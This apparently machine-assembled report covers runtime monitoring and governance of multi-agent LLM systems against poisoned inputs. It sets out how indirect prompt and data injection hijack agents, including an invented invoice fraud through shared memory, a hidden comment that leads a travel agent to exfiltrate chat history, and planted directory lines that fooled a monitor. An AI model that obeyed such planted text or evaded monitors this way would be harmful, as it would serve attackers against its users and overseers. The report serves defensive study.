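# Detecting when AI agents depart from their objectives after poisoned inputs: runtime monitoring and governance of multi-agent systems

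## What does it mean for an agent to depart from its objective after a poisoned input?

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means watching agents while they work to notice when one has stopped doing its assigned job. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. It might read a mailbox, look up a customer, fill in a form and send a payment, with nobody approving each step. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. A poisoned input is material in which someone has planted instructions or false facts to change what the agent does. An agent that acts on this material may end up serving whoever tampered with it. An organisation that runs several agents together also needs rules about what each agent may do based on what another agent tells it. Governance means setting these rules and checking that the agents follow them while they run.

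### How agents work, alone and together

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents are usually built. A program keeps a running text, called the context, which starts with the developer's instructions on how the agent should behave and which tools it has (the system prompt). The program adds the user's request and sends the whole context to a language model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, meaning one action on the outside world such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The trajectory is the ordered record of the model's stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results in one such run.

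Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes or records that later runs can read. An agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent. The agent or program that divides the work and assigns the parts is called an orchestrator. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as one whose agents have delegated authority over tools, share persistent memory, and coordinate by sending one another messages. Shared memory and messages matter most here because they can carry a sentence that one agent read to another agent that never saw where it came from.

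### Why planted text can steer an agent

SQL injection is a related problem in older software, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is the command, so the database engine never treats the rest as one. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models cannot separate commands from other text in this way. A model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text so far. His example is a recruiting system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling it to approve him. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as earlier text. David C thinks the weakness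 may never go away entirely, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using.

Every token in a model's context passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes the confusion to this mechanism's lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers add their own distinctions by putting delimiters around outside text, labeling it by source, and warning the model not to obey it. These measures help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they are not a hard security boundary.

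Models do not reliably separate data from instructions, though good ones do so most of the time. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the automated attacks that reached it directly through chat, and more often when the attack arrived through tools and external content. Agents get most of what they read through those indirect channels.

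Planted instructions that reach an agent through retrieved content go by the name of indirect prompt injection. Choi and colleagues stretch the name to cover planted data as well, and they write the difference down compactly. Let *I* stand for the instructions, *T* for data the agent can trust (the sender field that the mail server fills in, say), *U* for untrusted data such as the body of an email, and *A* for the attacker's text, which always enters as part of *U*. In slightly simplified notation:

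- Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
- Data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

Under instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its orders, and it drops the user's task for the attacker's. Under data injection, it continues the user's task but uses the attacker's data as if it were trusted fact. Defences against instruction injection may not stop data injection. On well-defended agents, Choi and colleagues got instruction injection to work at most 0.7% of the time and data injection up to 50%.

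### An invented example: three agents and an invoice

In this invented example, a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. On Monday an intake agent opens an email from a regular supplier and reads the attached PDF invoice. The goods and the amount are genuine, but an attacker has added a paragraph saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The intake agent passes the invoice and the new number to a records agent, which stores the number in the supplier's record, in a memory that all three agents share. On Wednesday a payment agent finds the invoice due, looks up the supplier's account number and sends the money to the attacker's account.

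Each action on its own is within the agents' permissions. The intake agent may read attachments and pass on their contents, the records agent may update supplier records, and the payment agent may pay an approved invoice to the account on file.

Attackers already write text for agents that can make payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found a live web page with a fully specified PayPal transaction and step-by-step directions for such agents. Google's scans of the public web showed a 32% rise in malicious planted instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, though neither company saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The invoice is less conspicuous than those pages because it contains no order to ignore anything, only a false statement of a kind that suppliers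 sometimes make truthfully. In Choi and colleagues' terms, the statement starts as untrusted data and gains the status of trusted data when the records agent saves it. That step is an ordinary database write, so the attacker does not have to forge anything at that point.

### Labelling the steps

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, offer a vocabulary for saying where in a run things went wrong. Their collection of 12,536 synthetic trajectories gives every step one of four labels:

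- **Benign (B):** the step serves the user's task.
- **Injection point (I):** the result that the agent reads at this step carries the poison, and the agent later acts on it.
- **Hijacked (H):** the action serves the attacker's goal.
- **Failed injection (F):** the result carries the poison, and the agent refuses it.

In one of their trajectories, a bank customer wants to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent checks his credit score and balance (both benign). It then looks up the fees, and the result includes a fake policy that requires it to send sensitive information to an outside address for review (injection point). The agent treats the policy as real and uses a legitimate banking tool to register the outside address as a payment beneficiary (hijacked).

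An injection point differs from a failed injection in what the agent does afterwards, so someone who sees only the fee lookup cannot yet tell which it is.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain allow only certain sequences of labels. A plus sign means "one or more".

| Pattern | Sequence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | B⁺ I H⁺ | Every step after the poisoned one serves the attacker |
| Partial hijack | B⁺ I H B⁺ or B⁺ I H H B⁺ | The agent follows the attacker for one or two steps, notices, and returns to the task |
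| Delayed execution | B⁺ I B⁺ H B⁺ | The agent carries on with the task, slips in one step for the attacker, and resumes |
| Failed attack | B⁺ F B⁺ | The agent refuses and finishes the task |

Laid end to end, the steps of the invoice case come out like this:

| Step | Agent and day | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake, Monday | Opens the supplier's email | Benign |
| 2 | Intake, Monday | Reads the PDF with the false notice | Injection point |
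| 3 | Intake, Monday | Passes on the invoice and the new account number | Hijacked (arguable) |
| 4 | Records, Monday | Looks up the supplier's record | Benign |
| 5 | Records, Monday | Overwrites the account number | Hijacked |
| 6 | Payment, Wednesday | Lists the invoices due | Benign |
| 7 | Payment, Wednesday | Reads the supplier's record | Benign |
| 8 | Payment, Wednesday | Pays the invoice | Hijacked |
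| 9 | Payment, Wednesday | Marks it as paid | Benign |

This sequence fits none of the patterns. It resembles delayed execution, in which the agent continues its normal work after the poisoned input and the harm comes later. But delayed execution has exactly one hijacked step, and this sequence has two or three with benign steps between them.

The scheme fits even less well when the record is split by agent. Whether step 3 is benign is a judgement call, because the intake agent's job is to pass on whatever an invoice contains. If it is benign, the intake agent's run contains a poisoned document but no refusal or hijacked step, and the scheme has no sequence for that. The records agent's run has a hijacked step but no injection point, because the poison arrived in the message that assigned its work, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the assignment. For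 the payment agent, step 7 becomes the injection point, because that is where it reads the false number. Its run is then B I H B, the sequence for a partial hijack, in which an agent notices its error and recovers, even though the payment agent noticed nothing.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain deliberately exclude multi-agent attacks and attacks through memory from their collection. The labels still work well for single steps, but the assumption that one poisoned input belongs to one run holds less well for these attacks.

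### Attacks, mistakes and drift

Suppose the intake agent had read the notice, noted that a paragraph in a PDF is not a valid way to change bank details, and passed on the invoice with the old account. It would have received a poisoned input but kept to its objective. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, makes the same distinction. It treats a planted instruction as an *attempt* to make the agent depart from its purpose, and counts a departure only if the agent's behaviour changes in a way that violates that purpose.

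Most attacks on the better models fail. On a tracker run by the safety company Gray Swan, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For an agent built on the stronger model, an alarm that reacts to planted text will mostly report failed attacks.

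An attack can succeed in diverting an agent without achieving the attacker's goal. Pinjari and Saint-Germain count a run as compromised once a single step serves the attacker. They cite WASP, a test of web agents in which planted text diverted the agents in 17% to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. By this definition, the invoice run would still count as compromised if the bank had rejected Wednesday's transfer and the attacker had received nothing.

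An ordinary mistake can leave almost the same trail. The intake agent might misread two digits of a genuine account number. The records agent would then store the wrong number and the payment agent would pay it, each assuming the previous agent's output was correct. Nguyen and colleagues describe this chain with a user ID, where one agent extracts the wrong ID from a conversation and the next fetches the wrong person's accounts. Agents can also obey text that nobody planted. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) gives the examples of to-do notes, formatting hints and system traces left in a document. An agent that acts on a stray note to "resend to all contacts" has deviated, in the sense that its action serves something other than its objective, but it hasn't been hijacked, because there is no attacker.

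Suppliers do change banks, and if this one really had, all nine steps would be benign but look exactly as they do in the table. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that deciding whether any action serves the user or an attacker requires facts about the world, such as who the user is and who his contacts are. Here the deciding fact is whose account it is, which the three agents' records don't include.

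Agents can also depart from their objectives gradually, without an attacker. Copty and colleagues point to studies in which agents hold to their goals less and less over long runs, or pick up the lapse from other agents' records. For example, a payment agent might, over some months, come to skip a second check on large invoices, and there would be no injection point to find. Confusingly, the literature calls several of these things "drift". Pinjari and Saint-Germain use the word for a change that an attacker causes, and explicitly distinguish it from Rath's "agent drift", which is slow degradation with no attacker. Copty and colleagues' "intent drift" covers any behaviour that breaks the agent's constraints, whatever the cause.

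### Departing from which objective?

An agent's objective is to carry out the user's task within its role and the organisation's rules. The task, the role and the rules are three separate standards for judging whether it has departed from that objective.

Copty and colleagues rank three sources of an agent's intent. The organisation's policies come first, then the role (the responsibilities and limits of the job the agent fills), then the developer's intent, as expressed in the system prompt and the choice of tools. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it cannot authorise what a higher one forbids. They leave the user's request off the list and test it against these sources, because a request can be mistaken, out of scope or malicious. An execution preserves intent only if every action in it is consistent with the intent profile these three sources define.

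This is stricter than asking whether the agent had permission. If a manager tells the payment agent to pay her private phone bill, the agent has the tool and the access, and paying would do exactly what the user asked, but it would still fall outside the agent's role. Conversely, a payment agent that refuses every invoice breaks no rule about payments but fails the user completely. The role can also determine how an agent should handle the same piece of text. Copty and colleagues note that a security agent may properly be asked to analyse a planted instruction, whereas a travel-planning agent should not follow it.

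In the invoice case, the time of the departure depends on the yardstick. Suppose the company's finance handbook requires a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes bank details. The records agent then breaks the organisation's rules on Monday, at step 5, when it changes the details without a call, although its access rights allow the change. On Wednesday the payment agent breaks no rule, because its role requires it to pay approved invoices to the account on file, but it fails the user's task, which was to pay the supplier. A monitor that checks actions against the handbook could flag the change two days before the money moves, while one that compares only the payment with the request has nothing to compare until step 8, and the two appear to match.

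If the handbook has no such rule, Monday's change violates no written policy. Copty and colleagues assume that an organisation's policies are authentic, but not that they are complete. Without the rule, the change can be judged only against the user's task, and only by someone who knows that the account is not the supplier's.

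## What can be established by watching a single run?

The nine steps of the invoice case form a record that a program could read as each step is added. In runtime verification, computer scientists check one actual run of a system against a formally stated property. The method is older than language models, and theorists have proved much about its limits. It settles some questions about a run exactly, but even with the best monitor it cannot settle others, such as whether a piece of untrusted text influenced an action.

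### Events, traces and verdicts

A monitor of this kind works on a simplified record. An engineer decides which steps count as events (a payment, say, or a confirmation by phone) and which data each event carries (an account number). The events of one run, in order, form its trace. A property is a rule that every complete trace either keeps or breaks. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone (2025), in *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, define a monitor as a function that takes the trace so far and returns one of three verdicts:

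- **Satisfied:** every possible continuation of the trace keeps the property.
- **Violated:** every possible continuation breaks it.
- **Not yet known:** some continuations keep it and others break it.

"Satisfied" and "violated" are final, since nothing that happens later can change them. Many runs end with the verdict still at "not yet known".

Testing examines actual runs, but the testers choose the inputs, usually before release. It can find errors but cannot show that there are none. Model checking examines every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system allows, so it can prove that the model contains no violation. *Give Me a Hand* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) places runtime verification between the two. Runtime verification examines the real system on whatever inputs arrive, including an attacker's, but its verdict covers only the current run, and the next run may violate the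 same property.

Nobody has a formal model of an AI agent complete enough to check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole system in advance as currently impractical when the system contains a large language model, and treats runtime verification as a complement to advance verification. A runtime monitor checks only the agent's visible actions, so it needs no access to the language model's reasoning.

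A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that no agent pays an unconfirmed account. A run that violates it does so at an identifiable step, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the payment agent eventually pays every approved invoice. No finite log can show a violation of this property, because the agent might still pay later. A monitor would therefore never return a "violated" verdict for it, even if the agent refused every invoice.

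### The invoice rule as a formula

"No payment to an account whose details were not confirmed" is a safety property. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, can express it in one line:

□ ∀*a* ( pay(*a*) → ◆ confirmed(*a*) )

Here □ means "at every point in the run", ∀*a* means "for every account *a*", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". So whenever an agent pays an account, somebody must have confirmed that account by then.

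Let *N* be the account number that the attacker put in the PDF. For *N* alone, the monitor is a machine with three states, one for each verdict:

```
                     confirmed(N)
 [ NOT CONFIRMED ] ----------------> [ CONFIRMED ]
   not yet known                       satisfied
         |
         |  pay(N)
         v
 [ PAID TOO EARLY ]
      violated
```

Any event without an arrow leaves the machine where it is. On the invoice trace it behaves like this:

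| Step | Event | State for *N* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Intake reads and forwards the invoice; records agent looks up the supplier | Not confirmed | Not yet known |
| 5 | Records agent stores *N* | Not confirmed | Not yet known |
| 6–7 | Payment agent lists invoices and reads the record | Not confirmed | Not yet known |
| 8 | Payment agent pays *N* | Paid too early | Violated |
| 9 | Payment agent marks the invoice as paid | Paid too early | Violated |

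The verdict stays open at step 5, because somebody could still ring the supplier on Tuesday, and changes at step 8. A company that wants the alarm on Monday has to formalise the handbook's rule instead, with store(*a*) in place of pay(*a*). The trace violates that formula at step 5. Under the original formula, if somebody confirmed *N* on Tuesday, the verdict for *N* would permanently become "satisfied". The verdict for the full formula, which covers every account, can never become "satisfied", because an agent could always pay another unconfirmed account later.

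Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related rule in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt-injection attacks on agents, through MonPoly, an existing monitor for formulas of this type. They illustrate the idea with two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions, while in the attacked run it goes to an account number that occurs only in the text of an email. A check on the last call alone cannot tell the two runs apart.

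A rule requiring prior approval for every financial action flagged 79.2% of the successful banking attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but also 44.0% of the legitimate runs. Kekatos and colleagues then narrowed the rule to transfers whose payee had never appeared as a recipient or sender in earlier account data. False alarms fell to 24.0% and detection to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates are rough because there were only 25 legitimate GPT-4o runs, but the narrower rule also raised 75 fewer false alarms across 700 legitimate banking runs from all the models in the collection. The study ran no agents, so it gives no evidence on how an agent behaves after a monitor blocks it.

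The approval rule did badly partly because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The user writes one message at the start and has no later turn to approve anything, so the rule flags every financial action. By contrast, in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything, the user explicitly approved the change beforehand in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

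### The monitor trusts its log

A formula gives a reliable result only if the events it checks are accurate. If the PDF also contained a claim that the company had "confirmed these details by phone on Friday", and the records agent logged a confirmation based on that claim, the machine would move to "confirmed" and the payment would pass.

Kekatos and colleagues tried this kind of attack on their own monitor. They inserted one line naming the attacker's account or address into each run that the monitor had flagged. When the line imitated a directory entry, the monitor passed 94.0% of the flagged banking runs and 99.0% of the flagged office runs as harmless. A mention in ordinary prose had no effect, because the monitor looked only for structured fields. They fixed the flaw by counting a payee as known only if the agent's own lookup had returned the name. After that change, none of the planted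 lines worked, and the monitor caught as many attacks as before with no extra false alarms.

The repaired check would still let the invoice payment through. At step 7 the payment agent does look up the genuine supplier record, which contains *N* because the records agent stored it there on Monday. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their repair does not cover an attacker who can compromise the tool that the agent queries. They also propose requiring that a trusted contact be older than the current session, which they could not test. A number stored on Monday may well meet that condition on Wednesday. They further propose explicit confirmation for any new payee, which would stop the payment if the system still treats *N* as new on Wednesday.

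### A purpose that no event records

An engineer can write □ ∀*p* ( pay(*p*) → serves_purpose(*p*) ), a well-formed formula requiring every payment to serve the user's purpose. But the monitor can't evaluate it, because no tool emits an event that reports when a payment serves that purpose.

More detailed events do not fully solve this, because a genuine change of bank can leave the same nine steps as the fraud. A monitor's verdict depends only on the trace, so it must be the same for both and wrong for one. The engineer can only have the monitor check something observable in place of the purpose, such as a phone confirmation, and accept that the two will not always match.

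Rules about types of action can miss harm that depends on what a text says. In R-Judge, a collection of 571 labelled agent records, most of the unsafe records are unsafe because a text leaks private details, misinforms or gives dangerous advice. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules about types of action (deleting, paying, sending and so on) on these records. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging records at random.

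### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

A monitor that reads the log after the run can detect the same violations as one placed in front of the payment tool, but only the second can block a payment. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies can be enforced by a mechanism that can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

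Schneider derives three conditions from this. The policy must judge each run by itself. If it rejects a partial run, it must also reject every continuation, because the run might end before later steps make it acceptable. And it must reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties.

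Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second state has no arrow for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message. Deleting the arrow for paying an unconfirmed account turns the invoice machine into the same kind of automaton. The invoice rule is a history-based access rule, since what an agent may do depends on what happened earlier. Basin and colleagues (2012) list such rules among the policies that Schneider's result covers.

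A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. No finite run can violate "nobody is denied a resource forever", but one can violate "nobody is denied it for longer than a fixed maximum". The company could likewise require payment within thirty days. A monitor would then detect the breach on day 31, but stopping the agent would not pay the invoice. This illustrates Schneider's point that some safety properties cannot be enforced by a monitor that can only stop the agent. A monitor that can also insert actions can enforce somewhat more.

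Monitorability is a weaker requirement that concerns verdicts, not enforcement. A property is usually defined as monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a final verdict. "The agent eventually pays invoice 17" qualifies even though it is a liveness property, because the payment would settle it. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" does not qualify if new invoices can always arrive, because its monitor would return "not yet known" for as long as it ran.

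### Properties that compare runs

The policy "Untrusted content did not influence this payment" fails Schneider's condition that a policy judge each run by itself, because influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. Schneider explains that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values the second variable takes in other possible runs.

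Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties in 2008. An ordinary property is the set of traces that comply with it. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the runs the system can produce. An everyday example is a service-level agreement about average response time, because the average can't be determined from a single response. The classic example from security is non-interference, which requires that changing one class of inputs never changes a given class of outputs.

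Micinski, Rabe and colleagues (2014) observed that standard temporal logics can refer to only one path of execution at a time, and designed logics that quantify over several. In the style of their HyperLTL, non-interference for the payment agent reads roughly as follows, with π and π′ standing for runs:

∀π ∀π′ ( □ (trusted inputs of π = trusted inputs of π′) → □ (payments of π = payments of π′) )

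Any two runs with the same trusted inputs must make the same payments, whatever the untrusted emails contained. A monitor that has one trace and no other information about the agent can only compare that run with itself, so it finds no violation even when the attack succeeds. It also can't confirm that an honest run meets the requirement, because another run might differ from it. A second run with the same trusted inputs but a different PDF and a different payee would be enough to show a violation. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys algorithms for monitoring this class of properties, which relate several executions.

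The comparison is even harder with agents because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Two runs may pay different accounts by chance, so a fair comparison needs many runs. Strict non-interference is also the wrong requirement for an agent that pays invoices, because the amount due is supposed to come from the PDF. The company wants to let the PDF influence the amount but not, by itself, the account.

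In practice, engineers approximate by rerunning the agent with the suspicious content masked or by tracking where each piece of data has travelled. A single-trace monitor can help only by enforcing a rule stricter than the real requirement. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow do this. For example, the company could forbid payment to any account number that first appeared in an email. One trace is enough to check this rule, which would have stopped the fraud but would also block payment to every supplier who announces a real change of bank by email.

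### Monitors for agents, built and proposed

Researchers were applying runtime verification to groups of agents before "agent" usually meant a system built on a language model. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) added runtime monitoring to JaCaMo, a framework in which programmers explicitly specify each agent's beliefs, plans and role. One component sends a copy of every message between agents to an external monitor. If the monitor reports a violation, a dedicated agent can warn the others.

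Their case study was a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds through a chat interface. They checked two properties of its dialogues:

- When an operator has asked the assistant to validate a bed plan and has received a result, the operator must decide what to do with it (accept the allocation, decline it or ask for an optimised one, for example) before changing the subject.
- When one agent asks another a question, the next message between agents must be the answer.

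A violation is any message that the pattern does not allow at that point. Both properties concern the order and type of messages, so a false bank account inside a well-formed answer would satisfy them. The case study shows that the mechanism works, but Engelmann and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. The framework records an agent's activity as moves between developer-defined states and counts how often each action leads from one state to another. From these counts it builds a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A model checker then recalculates quantities such as the agent's greatest chance of success or the expected number of steps to the end, and it can raise an alert when one of them crosses a threshold.

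Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs. After forming a hypothesis, it might search the code base 75% of the time and look for similar function calls the other 25%. A very high expected number of steps suggests that it is stuck in a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept that has no measured detection results and has not been tested against poisoned inputs. It would probably have trouble with the invoice, because the payment agent usually reads a record and pays what it lists. The model would look different only if the developer had made "account changed since the last payment" one of the states.

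Other work addresses how to write the rules. In *AgentLTL* (2026), temporal constraints refer directly to tool calls and their recorded responses, so nobody has to translate an English rule into logic first. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes that language models do that translation and also predict how a run is likely to continue, while a formal monitor gives the final verdict. It is a vision paper and contains no experiment.

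### When no monitor receives the whole trace

So far the monitor has received all nine steps. In a company, the payment agent may have its own monitor that receives only Wednesday's events. If a clerk confirmed the account by phone on Tuesday and the confirmation is recorded in the records agent's log, that monitor detects a payment without a confirmation and raises a false alarm.

Catta and colleagues work through the same problem in a smart home. A monitor must check that the coffee machine is running whenever the tenants are awake and in the bathroom, but it receives data only from the motion sensors. A standard monitor assumes that an event missing from its data did not happen, so it returns "violated" even though the coffee was brewing. They instead use a monitor with six verdicts, some of which mean that it lacks the information to decide, and let monitors exchange observations at a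 cost. On 10,000 randomly generated formulas, the monitors that exchanged observations reached a definite verdict on 9,020, compared with 5,760 for standard monitors. These results concern logic and a simulated house, with no attacker and no traces from language-model agents.

Messages also take time to arrive. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which agents review a software change. One agent runs the tests and reports a pass. It later finds a failure, but its second report is still in transit when another agent, the committer, merges the change. A central monitor that sorts events by the time of sending would place the failure before the merge and conclude that the merge should not have happened. Bollig's logic evaluates the merge using only the events that could have reached the committer by then, so it allows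 the merge.

Bollig proved that each agent's local monitor computes the right answer in this sense and checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The evaluation is preliminary and measures the monitors' overhead, not whether they detect attacks. A correct local verdict also may not prevent a loss. If a clerk withdraws a mistaken confirmation of *N* on Wednesday morning and the payment agent pays before the message arrives, the payment agent's monitor has applied the rule correctly even though the attacker has the money.

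## How can a monitor judge whether an action still serves the task?

A formal monitor cannot check whether a payment serves its purpose, because no event in the trace records the purpose. A language model can use the user's request and the log of the run to estimate whether an action makes sense for that request. It may approve an action that doesn't serve the request or reject one that does. Its accuracy depends largely on what the monitor compares the action with. Researchers have tried the user's request, a plan made in advance, the agent's standing role, and patterns learned from labelled runs.

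### A second model that reads the agent's reasoning

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source agent safeguards that Meta uses in production. One, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that scans incoming text for typical attack phrasing, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Another, AlignmentCheck, is meant to catch attacks that get past that scan. It is a larger language model that reads the agent's reasoning while the agent works and looks for signs that the agent's goal has changed. Developers prompt it with a few worked examples instead of training it for this job, and Chennabasappa and colleagues still call it experimental.

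LlamaFirewall gives the example of an AI travel agent planning a beach holiday. A review site contains a hidden comment telling the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. If PromptGuard detects the comment, the page never enters the agent's context. Otherwise, the agent may start summarising the chat history, which has nothing to do with planning a holiday. AlignmentCheck should flag this change and halt the run before the agent sends anything.

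The invoice fraud gives a monitor much less to detect. The PDF contains no attack phrasing for PromptGuard to match. The records agent's reasoning on Monday would be something like "the supplier has new bank details, so I should update the record", which is what a conscientious clerk would think. On Wednesday the payment agent reasons that an invoice is due, looks up the account and pays. AlignmentCheck looks for a change of goal, but here the account number is wrong and both agents' goals are unchanged.

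### Scoring each step against the user's request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, turn the comparison with the user's request into a definition. They argue that a monitor should not try to decide whether an instruction is harmful, since an attacker can make a harmful instruction sound harmless. It should decide whether the instruction helps with something the user asked for. Let *e* be an instruction or a proposed tool call, and let *T* be the set of tasks in the user's messages. Then:

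aligned(*e*) ⇔ there is a task *t* in *T* such that *e* contributes to *t*

"Contributes to" means that *e* helps achieve *t*, given the conversation so far. Task Shield approximates this with a language model in four steps:

1. It extracts the user's tasks from the user's messages and keeps them in a list.
2. It extracts every directive from the agent's messages, the proposed tool calls and the tool results, including directives that are only implied.
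3. It gives each directive a score between 0 and 1 for its contribution to each task, and adds up the scores.
4. If the total is 0, it treats the directive as misaligned. It blocks a misaligned tool call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. If the directive came from a tool result, it passes the result on with a warning attached.

Jia and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the shield. Under the most effective of three attacks, the shield cut the attacker's success rate from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed 69.8% of its users' tasks under attack, up from 50.1%. Banking remained the weakest area, with 6.3% of attacks still succeeding. The best current models resist most attacks without a shield, so adding one would help them less.

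The threshold of zero is lenient, and probably has to be, because many legitimate steps help only indirectly. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a dentist's appointment and the agent looks up the dentist's contact details, which the shield should accept as supporting information. Paying an invoice similarly requires the supplier's account number, so the shield would count both storing the number and paying to it as contributing to the user's task.

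In another example, the user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", and the list contains an electricity bill. Paying the bill is aligned because the user let the list determine the tasks. This makes the method usable for real delegation, but anyone who can write to the list can add tasks that count as aligned. A company that tells an agent to process whatever invoices arrive lets suppliers add tasks in a similar way through their PDFs.

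### A plan made before the agent reads anything

Another approach is to decide what the agent should do before any outside text can influence the decision. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the AgentDrift collection of labelled trajectories, describes a defence in which a planning model receives only the user's request. The model lists the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of the parameters for each call and where their values should come from. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist contains both cities. A planted instruction to book a flight from London to New York would use the expected tool but fail the checklist.

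Real tasks often need steps that nobody could have planned, so DRIFT examines departures from the plan instead of forbidding them all. It sorts tools by the damage they can do:

- **Read** tools, such as one that lists the inbox, only retrieve information. DRIFT allows them even when they are not in the plan.
- **Write** tools change or delete data.
- **Execute** tools affect third parties, for example by sending an email.

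A validating model decides whether an unplanned write or execute call fits the user's original intent. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. If not, DRIFT asks the user for approval. Li and colleagues counted these requests as refusals in their tests. A third model strips tool results of any instructions that conflict with the user's request, so they do not stay in the agent's memory.

Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, again on AgentDojo:

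| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan with departures examined | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| The same, with conflicting instructions removed | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all attacks, but it also prevented the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. These failures were concentrated in tasks of three or more steps. Examining departures from the plan recovered most of the lost tasks but allowed some attacks to succeed. On AgentDyn, a newer test with more open-ended tasks, every defence that Li and colleagues tried did badly, including their own. With CaMeL, a defence that uses a strict fixed plan, the agent completed no tasks. Li and colleagues think real work resembles AgentDyn more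 than the older tests, and the example of an agent that handles other people's invoices probably supports their view.

Suppose the user tells the payment agent to pay the invoices due this week. The planner's steps would be roughly to list the invoices, read each supplier's record, pay, and mark the invoices as paid. The checklist would take the amount from the invoice and the account number from the supplier's record. Wednesday's run follows that plan exactly, including the parameters. DRIFT could check the flight because the user had named both cities, but people who ask an agent to pay invoices don't give it the account numbers.

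It does no better on Monday, because the records agent's assignment is a message from the intake agent that already contains the attacker's number. A planner that accepts this assignment would build the false number into its checklist. If a person had instead asked the records agent to "file this invoice", overwriting the account would be an unplanned write, and a model would have to decide whether it fits the user's intent with little more information than AlignmentCheck has. The removal step would not help either, since a notice about a new bank account does not conflict with a request to pay.

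### Comparing behaviour with a standing role

A user's request is often a single sentence that leaves out most of what the organisation expects of the agent. Copty and colleagues therefore compare the agent's behaviour with an intent profile, which combines the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. A language model extracts the profile once, and does so again only when one of these sources changes. The profile has five parts: the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, the conditions on its tools, the conditions on its data, and what it must refuse or pass to someone else.

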